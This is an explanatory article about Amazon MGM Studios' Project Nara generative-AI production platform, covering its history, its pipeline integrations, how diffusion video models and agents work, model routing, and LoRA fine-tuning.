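# Project Nara, Amazon's AI platform for making films and television

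## What is Project Nara, and where did it come from?

Project Nara is a software platform for making films and television series with generative AI models, which produce new pictures, video or sound. Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film and television studio, built it on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to Drop Media's *Prime Video orders three animated series* (2026), the studio and AWS presented Nara on 27 May 2026 at AI on the Lot, an annual industry conference, held that day at Culver Studios in Culver City, California. There they also announced the GenAI Creators' Fund, which gives selected creators and startups money, access to Nara or expert support, and three animated series that had come out of the fund.

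Much of what outsiders know about Nara comes from that day's press release, which TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund* reprinted at length. Amazon described a shared workspace where a team working on an animated or live-action production can generate and edit video, leave comments and track progress. The workspace connects to programs that artists already use: Maya and Blender for 3D modelling and animation, Nuke for combining the layers of a picture, Unreal Engine for rendering scenes in real time, and Adobe's design and editing software. It uses both other companies' video models and models that Amazon MGM Studios trained on its existing intellectual property.

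Amazon also listed five features. Nara routes each task to whichever AI model suits it best. Each production makes the next one faster, which Amazon calls "compounding intelligence". AI agents carry creative context from one title to another. A "camera-to-cloud data bridge" preserves data from the set, and a provenance record shows where each element came from. Amazon gave no measurements for any of these features, so for now they are best read as design goals.

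Only Amazon MGM Studios and the creators it picks for the Fund may use Nara. Amazon doesn't sell it, so rival studios, reviewers and researchers can't sign up and test it.

### From a new job to a closed beta

Project Nara's public history begins with a staff memo in late August 2025. TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising* reports that Mike Hopkins, head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, moved Albert Cheng from running Prime Video in the United States to leading the company's AI investments in entertainment. Hopkins gave the speed of change in AI as one of two reasons for the reshuffle. According to the memo, as quoted by IBC, Cheng would lead investment in "new tools for our creative partners". Walsh (2025) covered the move on 29 August in *Amazon Prime Video VP Albert Cheng shifts to role with AI content*.

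By the next day, Amazon had posted a job advertisement for a founding designer to work on an unnamed "AI-powered creative suite". The suite would bring storyboarding, character design, animation, scene composition and localization (adapting a programme for other languages and countries) into one workspace. The team called itself a "startup within Amazon". A brief that specific probably took longer than a day or two to write, so planning had very likely started before Hopkins announced Cheng's new post. Amazon described the same suite and stages of work in a second advertisement, for a design technologist.

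marsmag's *Amazon’s Next Big Bet*, a newsletter article apparently from September 2025, took the two advertisements as evidence of an animation tool for use inside Amazon and possibly for license to other studios. That reading was reasonable and partly right. The first series from the Fund are all animated, but Nara also covers live action, and Amazon has so far shared it only with chosen partners.

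In November 2025, AI Studios, the division that builds Nara, got its first layer of managers. TheWrap's *Amazon Original Sports Content Head Matt Newman Joins AI Studios Division* names Newman as head of live action, Jessica Fan as head of animation and June Lee as head of business development and operations, all under Cheng. Walsh (2025), in *Amazon bolsters AI Studios division*, reported the appointments on 10 November. AI Studios makes programmes as well as tools, which would explain the heads of live action and animation. Amazon's advertisement for production leaders, *Creative Executive, AI Studio*, sought people to supervise live-action projects made with generative tools through to the finished image.

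Accounts differ on when AI Studios began. A Reuters report, which the Philippine news site Interaksyon republished as *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026), put the launch in August 2025. Cheng told Samantha Masunaga of the Los Angeles Times that it was "last fall", and in *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026), Masunaga counted back eight months from early June, which gives roughly October. These accounts may not conflict, since Cheng had the job in August and a staffed division by the autumn.

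The Reuters report of 4 February 2026 gave the first public timetable. Amazon would start a closed beta, a trial of unfinished software by invited users, in March and expected to have results to share by May. Cheng described a team small enough to feed with two pizzas, mostly product engineers and scientists. The people working with the team included *Maleficent* director Robert Stromberg, actor and producer Kunal Nayyar, and Colin Brady, a former animator at Pixar and the effects house ILM.

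Cheng's reasons for the project are mostly financial. He told Reuters that productions now cost so much that a studio can make few of them and take few risks. Prime Video needs more original programmes, and he told Masunaga that he wants to make more shows for the same money. He also thought consumer AI tools lacked the fine control a director needs, a gap he called "the last mile".

The name Nara was public by 28 February, when Amazon's advertisement for a support engineer, *Lead Support Engineer, AI Studios Engineering* (2026), was online. The advertisement appeared on another job board on 10 March. The person hired would be the sole point of contact for everyone who needed help with Nara, and would build AI agents to share the work. Having only one support engineer suggests that Nara had few users, as one would expect in the month the beta was due to open.

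Amazon was using AI in production before then. Interaksyon reports that the director Jon Erwin combined AI with live-action footage in battle scenes for the second season of the biblical drama *House of David*. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reports that Cheng spoke in March of using AI to plan scenes before filming and for effects afterwards. Neither account mentions Nara, so this work may have nothing to do with it.

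Masunaga reports that the beta testers had eight weeks to produce an animated short, and that Amazon chose the three series from the results. Amazon lost one of the three within days, when Jorge R. Gutierrez, the creator of *Punky Duck*, withdrew on 29 May, according to an update in Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. Nara was "still in beta mode" when Masunaga wrote in early June.

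That is still the latest explicit description of its status. Later evidence comes from recruitment. In a job advertisement online by 30 July, Amazon wrote that live-action, animated and franchise productions "run on Nara today", but didn't name any titles or say how many there were. Around the start of September, Amazon was looking for software engineers to extend Nara and a machine learning engineer to work on its underlying systems. This is consistent with the studio using Nara on real productions while still building it. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Amazon has declared the beta over or opened Nara to outside customers.

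Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back*, reported on 27 October that Prime Video was streaming *Castle Walls*, a two-episode melodrama from the Turkish company Ay Yapım, with AI doing much of the visual work. Without further evidence, *Castle Walls* should not count as a Nara production. Ay Yapım is not among the creators Amazon named in May, and a series can stream on Prime Video without being made on Amazon's production platform.

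### What the sources can show

Amazon has disclosed little technical detail about Nara, and the material that exists varies a good deal in what it can support.

The press release and Cheng's interviews are good evidence of Amazon's intentions and public commitments, such as the restriction on who may use Nara, but weak evidence that any of it works. Agreement among news outlets adds little, because they mostly relied on Cheng for their accounts of Nara's purpose and benefits. Interaksyon, Axios and Masunaga, for example, are largely repeating Cheng when they describe a tool that leaves people in charge of the creative decisions. Reporters add more where they record events outside Amazon's control, such as Gutierrez's departure.

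Job advertisements are in some ways more revealing, because recruiters have to tell engineers what they will be working on. One Amazon advertisement names CreativeFlux, the internal system that trains and runs the AI models behind Nara. But advertisements are promotional, many are undated, and they mix facts about the present with what the company hopes will happen. For example, the "day in the life" passage in Amazon's support advertisement describes an engineer solving effects problems on major productions, but the company had not yet hired anyone for that job.

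Published research on video generation explains how such models work and where they tend to fail, which indicates the problems Nara has to overcome. But this research covers other systems, so it can't establish whether Nara overcomes them.

### Pipelines and shots

A studio pipeline is the sequence of steps, software and file hand-offs that turns a script into finished pictures. Its basic unit is the shot, the footage between one cut and the next. An eleven-minute cartoon whose shots average four seconds has 165 of them, and the characters and places have to match across them all.

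In animation, storyboard artists first draw the script as a series of panels, and an editor times the panels against rough sound. Designers decide how the characters, props and places look. In 3D animation, modellers then build those designs as digital objects, and riggers give the characters movable skeletons. Layout artists place the characters and camera in each shot, animators make the characters move and act, lighting artists set the lights, and computers render the frames. Compositors combine the separately rendered layers (a character, a background, smoke) into one image. Editing starts with the storyboard and continues throughout, so that unwanted scenes can be cut before the studio pays to animate them.

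A live-action production also starts from a script and often from storyboards, sometimes with a rough digital version of the difficult scenes, called previsualization. The next step is the shoot, which animation doesn't have, where a camera records actors, sets and light together. The editor selects and cuts the takes. Effects artists make digital elements for the shots that need them, matching the real camera's movement and the direction of the real light. Compositors combine these elements with the footage, and work on colour and sound follows.

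Both pipelines depend on files that the next person can edit. A compositor who receives a character and a background as separate layers can darken one without changing the other. Most generative models produce a finished video clip, which has no separate layers and no camera to move.

### How a video model makes a shot

A generative video model produces video from text, images or other video. The common method is diffusion. Amazon wrote in its CreativeFlux advertisement that the system trains and runs diffusion models.

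Training starts with real clips. A program takes a clip x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

Here t is the noise level, and āₜ falls from almost 1 (a nearly clean clip) to almost 0 (nearly pure static) as t rises. In the standard version, the model receives the noisy clip xₜ, the level t and usually a caption, and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between its prediction and the noise the program added. After training on a very large number of clips, the model can separate the static from the picture at every noise level.

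To generate something new, the program starts with only static. The model predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times. Broad shapes emerge before details.

Text steers the process because the model learned from clips with captions. A widely used technique strengthens the effect by making two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference between them:

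ε̂ = ε(without prompt) + w · [ε(with prompt) − ε(without prompt)]

When w is 1, this is just the prediction with the prompt. A higher w makes the result follow the text more closely but usually reduces variety, and if w is too high the picture starts to look oversaturated. An image can also steer the process. For example, an artist might supply a finished drawing as the first frame, and the model generates the frames that follow.

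A video model typically works on all the frames of a short clip together, in compressed form, so that each frame influences the others. This keeps movement consistent within a shot. The next shot ordinarily starts from new random noise, so unless someone supplies a reference picture or some other constraint, a green jacket may change shade or become a different garment after the cut.

### What an AI agent adds

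An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out a multi-step task by operating other software. It receives a goal and a list of programs it may use. It then chooses an action, receives the result, and uses that result to choose the next action, until it determines that the task is complete or a person steps in.

If a director wanted a character's coat changed from blue to red in nine shots, a video model could attempt one shot at a time. An agent could find all nine in the production's database, send each to a suitable video model with the right reference picture, compare the new coats with one another, redo any that didn't match, and load the results into Nuke for a compositor to check. This example is hypothetical because Amazon has not explained how Nara's agents divide up such work. If the agent picked the wrong reference picture at the start, the coat would be wrong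 in the same way in all nine shots.

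## What does it offer a studio pipeline?

Amazon listed the functions of Nara's workspace in a press release reprinted by TV Technology, but didn't explain them. They are generating video, making edits, giving feedback and tracking progress. Amazon's job advertisements give some more detail, although several don't name Nara and refer only to an AI creative suite for Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios.

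### The workspace

An artist gives a model a prompt, a picture or an existing clip, and the model generates new video. Nara also handles other media. Amazon has advertised for an engineer to put image, video and audio models into production. Its advertisement for a manager to run CreativeFlux lists "asset generation" among Nara's functions. An asset is any element that a production can reuse, such as a character, a chair or a painted street. Artists can use a chair in forty shots if it has its own file, but not if it exists only in a generated clip.

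"Make edits" could mean cutting shots together or changing the picture within a shot, and Amazon probably means both. Amazon's *Principal Product Manager* advertisement lists "editorial", the industry's word for cutting, as part of the planned suite, and the person hired would test "video-to-video transforms". In these transforms, a model alters existing footage but keeps the movement, so a daytime chase might become the same chase at night.

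In most studios, supervisors watch the newest versions of shots in sessions called dailies and attach notes to particular frames. Amazon seems to want Nara to fit that routine. The product manager would define "review/handoff primitives", the basic functions for commenting on a shot and passing it on. In an advertisement for a programme manager, Amazon describes checking with an effects supervisor that a new feature suits the supervisor's approval process.

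Tracking progress requires a database that records each shot's latest version, who is working on it and whether anyone has approved it. Studios already buy products for this, such as Autodesk's Flow Production Tracking. Amazon hasn't said whether Nara replaces them or exchanges data with them.

The CreativeFlux advertisement also mentions "pipeline orchestration", which goes further than tracking. An orchestration system starts each job once the jobs it depends on have finished. If a designer changes a character's boots in a cartoon with 165 shots, a person could easily miss a shot that needs updating, but the system can find every shot that shows the boots and queue it for a new render.

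Amazon also lists "ideation" without defining it. It probably means trying out looks and moments with quickly generated pictures before anyone commits to a design. Amazon's job advertisement for a principal designer adds localization and a "shot-to-scene flow", presumably a way to build a series of matching shots. Neither is in the press release, so Amazon may have postponed or dropped them.

For live action, the product manager is responsible for work from previsualization to "final pixels", the finished image. Amazon's advertisement for creative executives describes using generative tools for concept pictures and storyboards before the shoot, and for digital effects and compositing after it. The programme manager's advertisement includes "digital second unit" productions. A second unit is a smaller crew that films landscapes, stunts and close-ups of objects while the director works with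 the main actors. A digital second unit would presumably generate some of that footage.

Live action also explains the "camera-to-cloud data bridge". Effects artists need a record of the lens, the camera's path and the lights. Without it, a creature they add to a filmed street slides across the pavement or has its shadow on the wrong side. Amazon promises to preserve data from the set but hasn't listed which measurements it keeps. In March, Cheng told Axios that with AI a crew can "see near-final visuals the same day". That would let a director reshoot while the set is still standing, but Cheng was describing Amazon's use of AI in general, not Nara.

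### The programs it connects to

Maya, made by Autodesk, is a standard program for building 3D characters, giving them skeletons and animating them. A Maya file holds a whole scene, including the shape of each object, the camera, and curves that describe how everything moves. Blender does much of the same work and can also render the finished frames. It is free, so small teams often use it for almost everything.

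Unreal Engine began as software for video games, which have to draw each frame in a fraction of a second. Film crews use that speed to try out camera positions and lighting without waiting for a render. On Stage 15 in Culver City, Amazon uses Unreal to create backdrops on a wall of screens behind the actors, and the crew can change the weather or time of day between takes.

Foundry's Nuke is for compositing. The artist builds a diagram of small operations, such as loading the character, softening its edges, darkening it, and placing it over the street. Anyone can later change one operation without changing the others. Amazon doesn't list the programs it means by "Adobe Suite", but they are probably Photoshop for painting, Premiere Pro for editing, and After Effects for moving graphics and lighter compositing.

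In its advertisements for the CreativeFlux engineer and a software developer, Amazon names a different set of tools: Maya, After Effects, Adobe Animate (for 2D animation) and Storyboard Pro (for drawing and timing storyboards). These are only examples, but unlike Nuke and Unreal, they lean towards 2D cartoons.

### What it means to connect an agent

The simplest connection to Maya could be an exchange of files with the workspace through a converter. In 2025 Amazon sought a design manager to explore such "adapters and data flows" between its suite and outside programs. A more convenient version would put a panel inside Maya, so that an artist could use a video model without leaving the scene. The CreativeFlux engineer would work on connections like this. In the most ambitious version, an AI agent would operate Maya itself, opening scenes, moving objects and starting renders.

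Amazon says Nara "integrates AI production agents" with these programs, which suggests the ambitious version, but the company has published no example of an agent doing such work.

Many programs from other companies now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to software. The program gives the model a list of permitted operations, such as "list the objects in this scene" or "render frame 40", and specifies what information each one needs.

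In July 2026, during the SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference, NVIDIA listed jobs that artists can hand to agents in this way. An agent can look for missing textures, flag inconsistent colour settings, make quick previews for dailies, or check a shot against the studio's technical rules. Blender had an MCP server by then, Unreal's editor had a connection on the way or already in use, and Foundry's Griptape could link agents to Nuke. Most of these jobs are chores, which seem the right place to start because they don't depend on creative judgments that software can't make, such as whether a jump is funny.

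Amazon hasn't said whether Nara uses MCP, and it's unclear how many of its connections work. The May press release described them in the present tense, but in *How animated short Flicker came to life*, apparently from September, Amazon wrote that its workspace "will connect" AI tools to the same five products. That article doesn't name Nara, and the future tense may be left over from an older text. Still, the five connections may not all have been finished when Amazon announced them.

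### Why a finished clip is not enough

Cheng said one of the biggest complaints he hears from creators is that "AI will not do what you want it to do", according to The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*. He said companies had built current generators for social media.

The form of the output is a large part of the problem. Amazon Science's *New Amazon Nova image- and video-generating models* describes Nova Reel, Amazon's older stand-alone generator, which turns text or an image into a six-second clip of 1280 by 720 pixels. At 24 frames a second, each clip has 144 frames of 921,600 pixels each.

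A compositor, by contrast, works with separate layers. For each pixel, the program works out the final colour C from the foreground colour F, the background colour B and the foreground's opacity α, which runs from 0 to 1:

C = α · F + (1 − α) · B

To darken the background, the compositor changes the background layer, B. A flat clip contains only the combined image, C. To recover the layers, software must find seven numbers for each pixel (three colour values for the foreground, F, three for B, and the opacity, α) from the three colour values in C. Infinitely many combinations fit, so the software has to estimate the answer from the surrounding picture. This is easier around a hard outline than around hair, rain or motion blur, where α lies between 0 and 1. Even a perfect cut-out leaves a hole in the background where the character stood.

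Changing the camera angle is also harder with only a clip. In Maya, an artist can lower the camera by 20 centimetres and render the same performance again. With a clip, the artist has to ask a model for a lower angle, and the performance may change too. In *Towards AI-Driven 3D Creation at the Speed of Thought*, Huang (2025) argues that AI-made content is often most valuable when people can still edit it in their existing programs.

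Many stand-alone generators now accept reference pictures and camera directions, and some can alter one object in an existing clip. NVIDIA's research at SIGGRAPH included a method for extracting surface materials from video models so that artists can reuse and relight them. But generators still usually produce a flat clip, so Project Nara's links to Maya and Nuke are probably more useful to a studio than another prompt interface.

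### One shot from storyboard to approval

Suppose a children's series needs a four-second, 96-frame shot of a rabbit in a yellow raincoat running down a wet street and jumping over a puddle. This example is invented because Amazon has not published a walkthrough of a shot on Nara.

| Step | What the artist does | What an agent or model could do | What passes on | Described or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
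| Storyboard | Draws the run, jump and landing; an editor times the panels | Turn sketches into colour versions or suggest other angles | Panels and a timed video | Amazon lists storyboarding; the model's task is inferred |
| Design | Paints the rabbit and street, then builds and rigs them in Maya | Make variations on a painting or generate small props | Reference pictures and 3D models | Amazon lists character design and asset generation; the division of work is inferred |
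| Layout | Places the rabbit, street and camera | Load the approved models and set the length to 96 frames | A 3D scene with a camera | Amazon mentions a "rig-aware layout flow"; the agent's task is inferred |
| Animation | Sets the main poses and the timing of the jump | Fill in movement between the poses | An animated scene and a rough preview | Amazon describes controlling poses on *Flicker*; filling in movement is inferred |
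| Generation | Chooses the references and picks the best version | Turn the preview into finished-looking frames and reject obvious failures | A numbered sequence of images | Amazon describes generating video from 3D assets; automatic rejection is inferred |
| Compositing | Combines the rabbit, street and rain in Nuke | Separate the rabbit from the background | A Nuke file and finished frames | Amazon names Nuke; the model's task is inferred |
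| Review | A supervisor comments on frames and approves the shot | Turn each comment into a task for the right artist | Approved frames for the editor, with a record of the steps | Amazon describes feedback and tracking; the agent's task is inferred |

*Flicker*, a short film by Amazon's in-house team FuzzyPixel, is the best evidence that Amazon works in roughly this order. The team storyboarded the film, painted concept art, drafted 3D sets and made the characters and props by hand. It then used the pictures to fine-tune AI models and the 3D assets to guide them. The results still drifted from the designs, and the artists spent more time than they wanted on manual corrections. Seungbae Bang, an applied scientist at the studio, then found a way to match the positions of a character's rig to the model's output, which gave the artists finer control over poses. The team still needed the 3D stage,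 both to guide the models and to make this fix possible.

A Prime Video job advertisement for a lead scientist is some evidence for the compositing step. Amazon wanted research on segmentation and matting, which separate a figure from its background, for use in compositing and effects. The advertisement didn't mention Nara, so the work may be for something else.

Generation would probably take many attempts. Seitz (2026), in *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*, reports that filmmaker David Bianchi's company made 1,200 renders for a clip of three minutes and 38 seconds. That is about five and a half renders for each finished second, or 22 for the rabbit. This is a rough guide, since the figure comes from one team with no stated connection to Nara, and some of the renders may have been still pictures. If an agent could discard renders with clear errors, such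 as a rabbit with three ears, the artist would have fewer to watch.

The 3D scene is most useful when someone asks for a change. Suppose the supervisor wants the rabbit to land three frames later, an eighth of a second. The animator moves the landing in Maya, and the shot goes through generation and compositing again with the same references. The raincoat may still come out slightly different, but the scene sets the camera's path and the new timing. With a stand-alone generator, the artist could slow down part of the clip or try to specify the delay in a prompt.

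### Is it the only "end-to-end" system?

Samira Bakhtiar, who runs the media and entertainment business at AWS, said at the launch that Amazon had built "the only end-to-end AI content creation ecosystem in the industry". She defined this as infrastructure, creative tools, distribution and funding. Amazon has all four, in AWS, Nara, Prime Video and the GenAI Creators' Fund, but the claim that no other company does is harder to defend.

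Netflix comes close to matching Amazon. In March 2026 Axios reported that Netflix had agreed to buy Ben Affleck's startup, which uses AI in post-production. Netflix also pays for programmes and streams them around the world, but it has no cloud business and has long rented computing from AWS. That difference matters to Amazon's shareholders, but a director who wants money, AI tools and an audience could find all three at Netflix. Barmack thinks Netflix is building AI into workflows largely out of viewers' sight, while Prime Video puts AI-made programmes on display.

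Adobe competes only on tools. It doesn't run a streaming service or commission television series, so it isn't end-to-end in Bakhtiar's sense. According to NVIDIA, Adobe is extending its AI agent across Firefly, Express and Creative Cloud, so that a user can describe a result and have the agent carry out the steps. Adobe has an advantage in tools because it owns the programs its agent operates, whereas Amazon has to connect to them from outside. Adobe also sells its tools to the public.

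Google is the strongest challenge to the claim. It has a cloud business, its own video models and YouTube. On 16 April 2026 Google Cloud and Avid announced that they would put generative and agentic AI into Media Composer, which the newsletter AIography describes as the editing program behind virtually every major studio film. Google DeepMind also has a deal with the film studio A24, which Barmack has covered. Google doesn't commission series on the scale of Prime Video, and whether YouTube counts as distribution for "cinematic" work is partly a matter of taste. Still, on a broad reading, Google has all four of Bakhtiar's parts too.

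Amazon assumes that Project Nara has rivals. In an advertisement for a marketing manager for the platform, it describes ending the day by revising "the differentiation story against the latest competitor release".

Amazon also makes the narrower claim that Nara itself is an "end-to-end" workspace, which is doubtful too. Amazon's *Software Development Engineer, Production and Post Production Technology* (2026), a job advertisement from January, describes a separate platform at the studio called Studio in the Cloud. It covers nine kinds of work, including dailies, editing, effects, sound, colour, mastering (making the final version) and delivery. Several of these overlap with Nara's functions, but only Studio in the Cloud includes the last steps before broadcast. A series made on Nara may therefore have to move to the other platform before it reaches viewers, and Amazon hasn't explained how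 the two connect.

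## Which AI models does it use, and how does it choose among them?

Project Nara uses video models from other companies alongside models that Amazon MGM Studios trained on its existing intellectual property. Much of the platform is ordinary software, such as the tools for comments and progress tracking, and only the models are trained on data. Amazon hasn't specified that the training material was films, and it could also include character designs, 3D models and storyboards.

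Amazon hasn't published a list of the models in either group, so the best clues come from suppliers, job advertisements and individual productions.

### Models from other companies

Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, has the clearest link to an Amazon series. In promotional text that Business Quest republished, Kling's makers credit it with the vast majority of the AI shots in *House of David*. They count 72 shots involving AI in the first season and more than four times as many in the second. *Amazon's AI Push Moves into Hollywood's Production Pipeline*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives a consistent figure of around 350 for the second season. An apparently sponsored Screen Daily article describes Kling as one of many AI tools used on the show.

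Kling's account, even if it is right, concerns Wonder Project, the independent studio that made *House of David*. That studio's choice of tools is weak evidence about a platform that Amazon built later. Kling may well be available in Nara, but Amazon hasn't confirmed it.

At Nara's launch, Samira Bakhtiar of AWS named Luma and fal as partners, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders*. She was describing AWS's wider business in creative AI, not Nara's components.

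Luma makes the Ray family of video models. In December 2024, Amazon and Luma agreed to offer Luma's models through Bedrock, the AWS service that lets customers use AI models from many developers, according to Amazon's *Luma AI announces new video model Ray 2* (2024). AWS now lists them as available there. Luma also trains its models on SageMaker HyperPod, an AWS service that coordinates large groups of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

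AWS is also an investor in Luma, according to Luma (2026). Both companies support Innovative Dreams, a production services firm run by Jon Erwin of *House of David*. Amazon could therefore easily add Luma's models to Nara, but none of these announcements shows that it has.

The evidence that Nara uses fal is a little stronger. fal runs other companies' models and lets developers reach them through one API, a standard way for one program to send requests to another. In May 2026 fal said it had more than 1,000 models. In *fal and AWS*, Lise, who manages fal's computing partnerships, writes that Amazon MGM Studios uses fal every day for production work in image, video, audio and 3D. Lise doesn't mention Nara, but a studio that already has this connection would have little reason to build a separate one for each outside model, so fal is probably how Nara reaches at least some of them.

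In return, AWS gives fal extra computing capacity when demand rises suddenly, such as after the release of a popular model. AWS is fal's "preferred" cloud provider, but not necessarily its only one. VentureBeat's *AWS nabs white hot gen AI media creation startup fal* found that one of fal's storage suppliers had described fal's GPUs as spread across many clouds. Unless Amazon's contract rules this out, pictures from an unreleased series could leave AWS when an artist uses a model through fal.

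### Amazon's own models

In one job advertisement, Amazon calls its in-house animation models "Genies" and lists them separately from "copilots" for live action and effects. The advertisement doesn't give the number of Genies or describe what each one does.

Some of the in-house models may not make pictures. Amazon mentions "reasoning and generation models" in its job advertisement for a manager of CreativeFlux, the system behind Nara's models. The reasoning models are presumably language models that plan an agent's steps. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Amazon also planned to work with several outside providers of language models, so Nara's agents may use a mixture of in-house and outside models.

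Amazon hasn't said whether it trained its video models from scratch, but it more likely fine-tuned existing ones. A general video model needs an enormous amount of footage to learn how water, cloth and faces move, and even a large studio's archive is small by comparison. Lionsgate chose fine-tuning in 2024, when it worked with the AI company Runway on a custom model. According to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, other studios were considering the same. If Amazon fine-tuned someone else's model, the result is still subject to the original model's licence.

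### How routing could work

Amazon calls Nara "model-agnostic", meaning it isn't tied to one model, but hasn't published how it chooses a model for each task. Artists may also be able to choose for themselves, since Amazon's *How animated short Flicker came to life at the crossroads of art* lists "a choice of AI tools in one place" as a feature of its workspace. Adobe Firefly users choose this way, comparing the results of several models and picking the best.

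Models differ enough for the choice to matter. In Sequoia Capital's *The Rise of Generative Media*, a podcast apparently from late 2025, fal co-founder Burkay Gur says that customers like Kling for visual effects and that Seedance is good at detailed textures. His co-founder Gorkem Yurtseven says customers usually combine an expensive, high-quality model with a cheaper "workhorse". fal's 100 largest customers use 14 models at once, sometimes in a chain. For example, one model makes a still picture, a second animates it and a third increases the resolution, so a single shot might need three routing decisions.

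An automatic router would probably work roughly like this:

1. The system records what the task requires, such as the length, resolution, characters and reference pictures, and whether the result is a draft or a finished shot.
2. It rules out models that can't do the task or whose rights conditions don't allow it. Amazon has said that other AI models won't absorb content made with its tools, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports, so a supplier that trains on its customers' uploads should fail this test.
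3. It compares the remaining models on likely quality and cost.
4. The chosen model generates the shot. Software checks for simple errors, such as the wrong number of frames, and an artist assesses the rest.
5. If the result isn't good enough, the system tries again with different settings or another model.

The cheapest model per attempt isn't always the cheapest overall. Suppose each attempt costs c in computing and r in an artist's time to review it, and has a probability p of being usable. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the expected cost of one usable shot is:

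expected cost = (c + r) / p

For the children's series about the rabbit in the yellow raincoat, suppose each attempt costs $0.50 with a cheap outside model, $4 with a premium outside model, and $2 with an in-house model trained on the rabbit. Each review costs $3 in artist's time. These costs and the chances of success in the table are invented.

| Task | Cheap outside model | Premium outside model | In-house model |
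|---|---|---|---|
| Rough version of the puddle jump for a planning meeting | 80% usable, $4.38 | 90% usable, $7.78 | 80% usable, $6.25 |
| Finished close-up of the rabbit | 5% usable, $70.00 | 20% usable, $35.00 | 40% usable, $12.50 |
| Finished wide shot of the flooded street, with no characters | 10% usable, $35.00 | 50% usable, $14.00 | 20% usable, $25.00 |

The router would send the rough version to the cheap model, the close-up to the in-house model and the flood to the premium model. For the close-up, the cheap model costs an eighth as much per attempt as the premium one but twice as much per usable shot, because an artist has to review 20 attempts on average. Rights can also change the choice. If the premium model's licence covered only drafts, the router would send the flood to the in-house model at $25.

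The router should also revise its estimates after failures. If the in-house model really succeeds 40% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. After five straight failures, the 40% estimate starts to look too high, and another model may be worth trying.

Good estimates require testing. Amazon MGM Studios has advertised for an effects specialist to run structured tests of new AI tools, measure their quality and document the results. Another of its job listings, *Education Programs Lead, AI Studios*, is for someone who would help coordinate test shoots with other companies' tools. Artists' approvals and rejections in Nara could provide more data. That may be part of what Amazon means by "compounding intelligence", although it hasn't explained the term.

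Test results go out of date quickly. Batuhan Taskaya, fal's head of engineering, told Sequoia Capital that the half-life of a top-five model on fal's platform was 30 days. At that rate, one in eight would still be in the top five after three months. This measures popularity rather than quality, and fal profits when customers want many models. Still, a router that used last year's tests would probably make poor choices.

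### Teaching a model one character

A general video model has not been trained on pictures of the rabbit. An artist can supply a reference picture with each request, or engineers can fine-tune the model so that it learns her appearance. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small, chosen set of pictures, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Gur thinks fine-tuning matters more for pictures than for text, because viewers can see the effect of even a small adjustment. A model trained on many styles can still fail to match the exact one a production needs.

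Changing every weight is expensive and creates a full-sized copy of the model for each show. A common alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. If W is one table of weights in the model, the adapted version is:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Training changes only B and A. A model contains many such tables, and the adapter has a separate B and A for each one the engineers choose to modify.

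AWS's *FLUX.2 Klein LoRA fine-tuning and image generation* shows how to fine-tune an image model on a small set of images. Training takes 15 to 45 minutes and produces an adapter, a separate file that AWS then loads together with the original model. A studio could keep one adapter for the rabbit and another for the look of her town. Adapters for video models usually take longer to train because each example contains many frames.

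A reasonable training set for the rabbit might be a few dozen approved, captioned pictures that show her from all sides, with different expressions and in different light. If some captions mention the raincoat and others describe her without it, the model can learn that the coat comes off. The model would also need clips to learn how she runs.

An adapter can keep the rabbit's face, proportions and drawing style consistent without a long prompt. It doesn't carry over details from the previous shot, such as the boot she has just lost. Her appearance may also still drift from the design, as happened in *Flicker* even after fine-tuning.

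Another common problem is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pictures instead of learning what they have in common. If the rabbit stands in front of a blue wall in every picture, the wall may appear in new shots too, or the model may be unable to turn her around. Engineers can test the model on situations that the training set doesn't include, such as the rabbit riding a bicycle at night, and stop training when those results get worse. Combining adapters can also make two characters in one shot resemble each other, because both adapters alter the same weights.

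Amazon probably uses adapters in Nara, but the evidence is indirect, coming from two Amazon job advertisements that don't name Nara. *Applied Scientist, Prime Video Generative AI* lists familiarity with LoRA, a type of adapter, as a plus. The other advertisement, for a lead scientist at Prime Video, mentions "parameter efficient training", the group of methods that includes LoRA.

### CreativeFlux and the computing behind the models

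Training and running Nara's models on CreativeFlux takes a great deal of computing power. Yurtseven estimates that generating one image takes about 100 times as much computation as handling 200 tokens of text (roughly 150 words) with a large language model. A five-second video in standard definition takes about 10,000 times as much, and 4K resolution multiplies that by ten.

Much of this work is comparing parts of the clip with one another. A video model divides the compressed clip into small pieces called tokens, and in the standard design it compares every token with every other. Taskaya gives the example of a video with 100,000 tokens and 50 steps of noise removal. Each layer of the model makes 10 billion comparisons at every step. A clip twice as long has twice as many tokens and needs four times as many comparisons, which is one reason generators tend to make short clips.

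Training needs many GPUs at the same time. In its advertisement for a machine learning engineer, Amazon asks for experience with "gang scheduling", which starts a job only when all the GPUs it needs are free. Otherwise, some GPUs would sit idle until the rest were free. The engineer would also work on checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. If a machine fails, training can resume from the last checkpoint.

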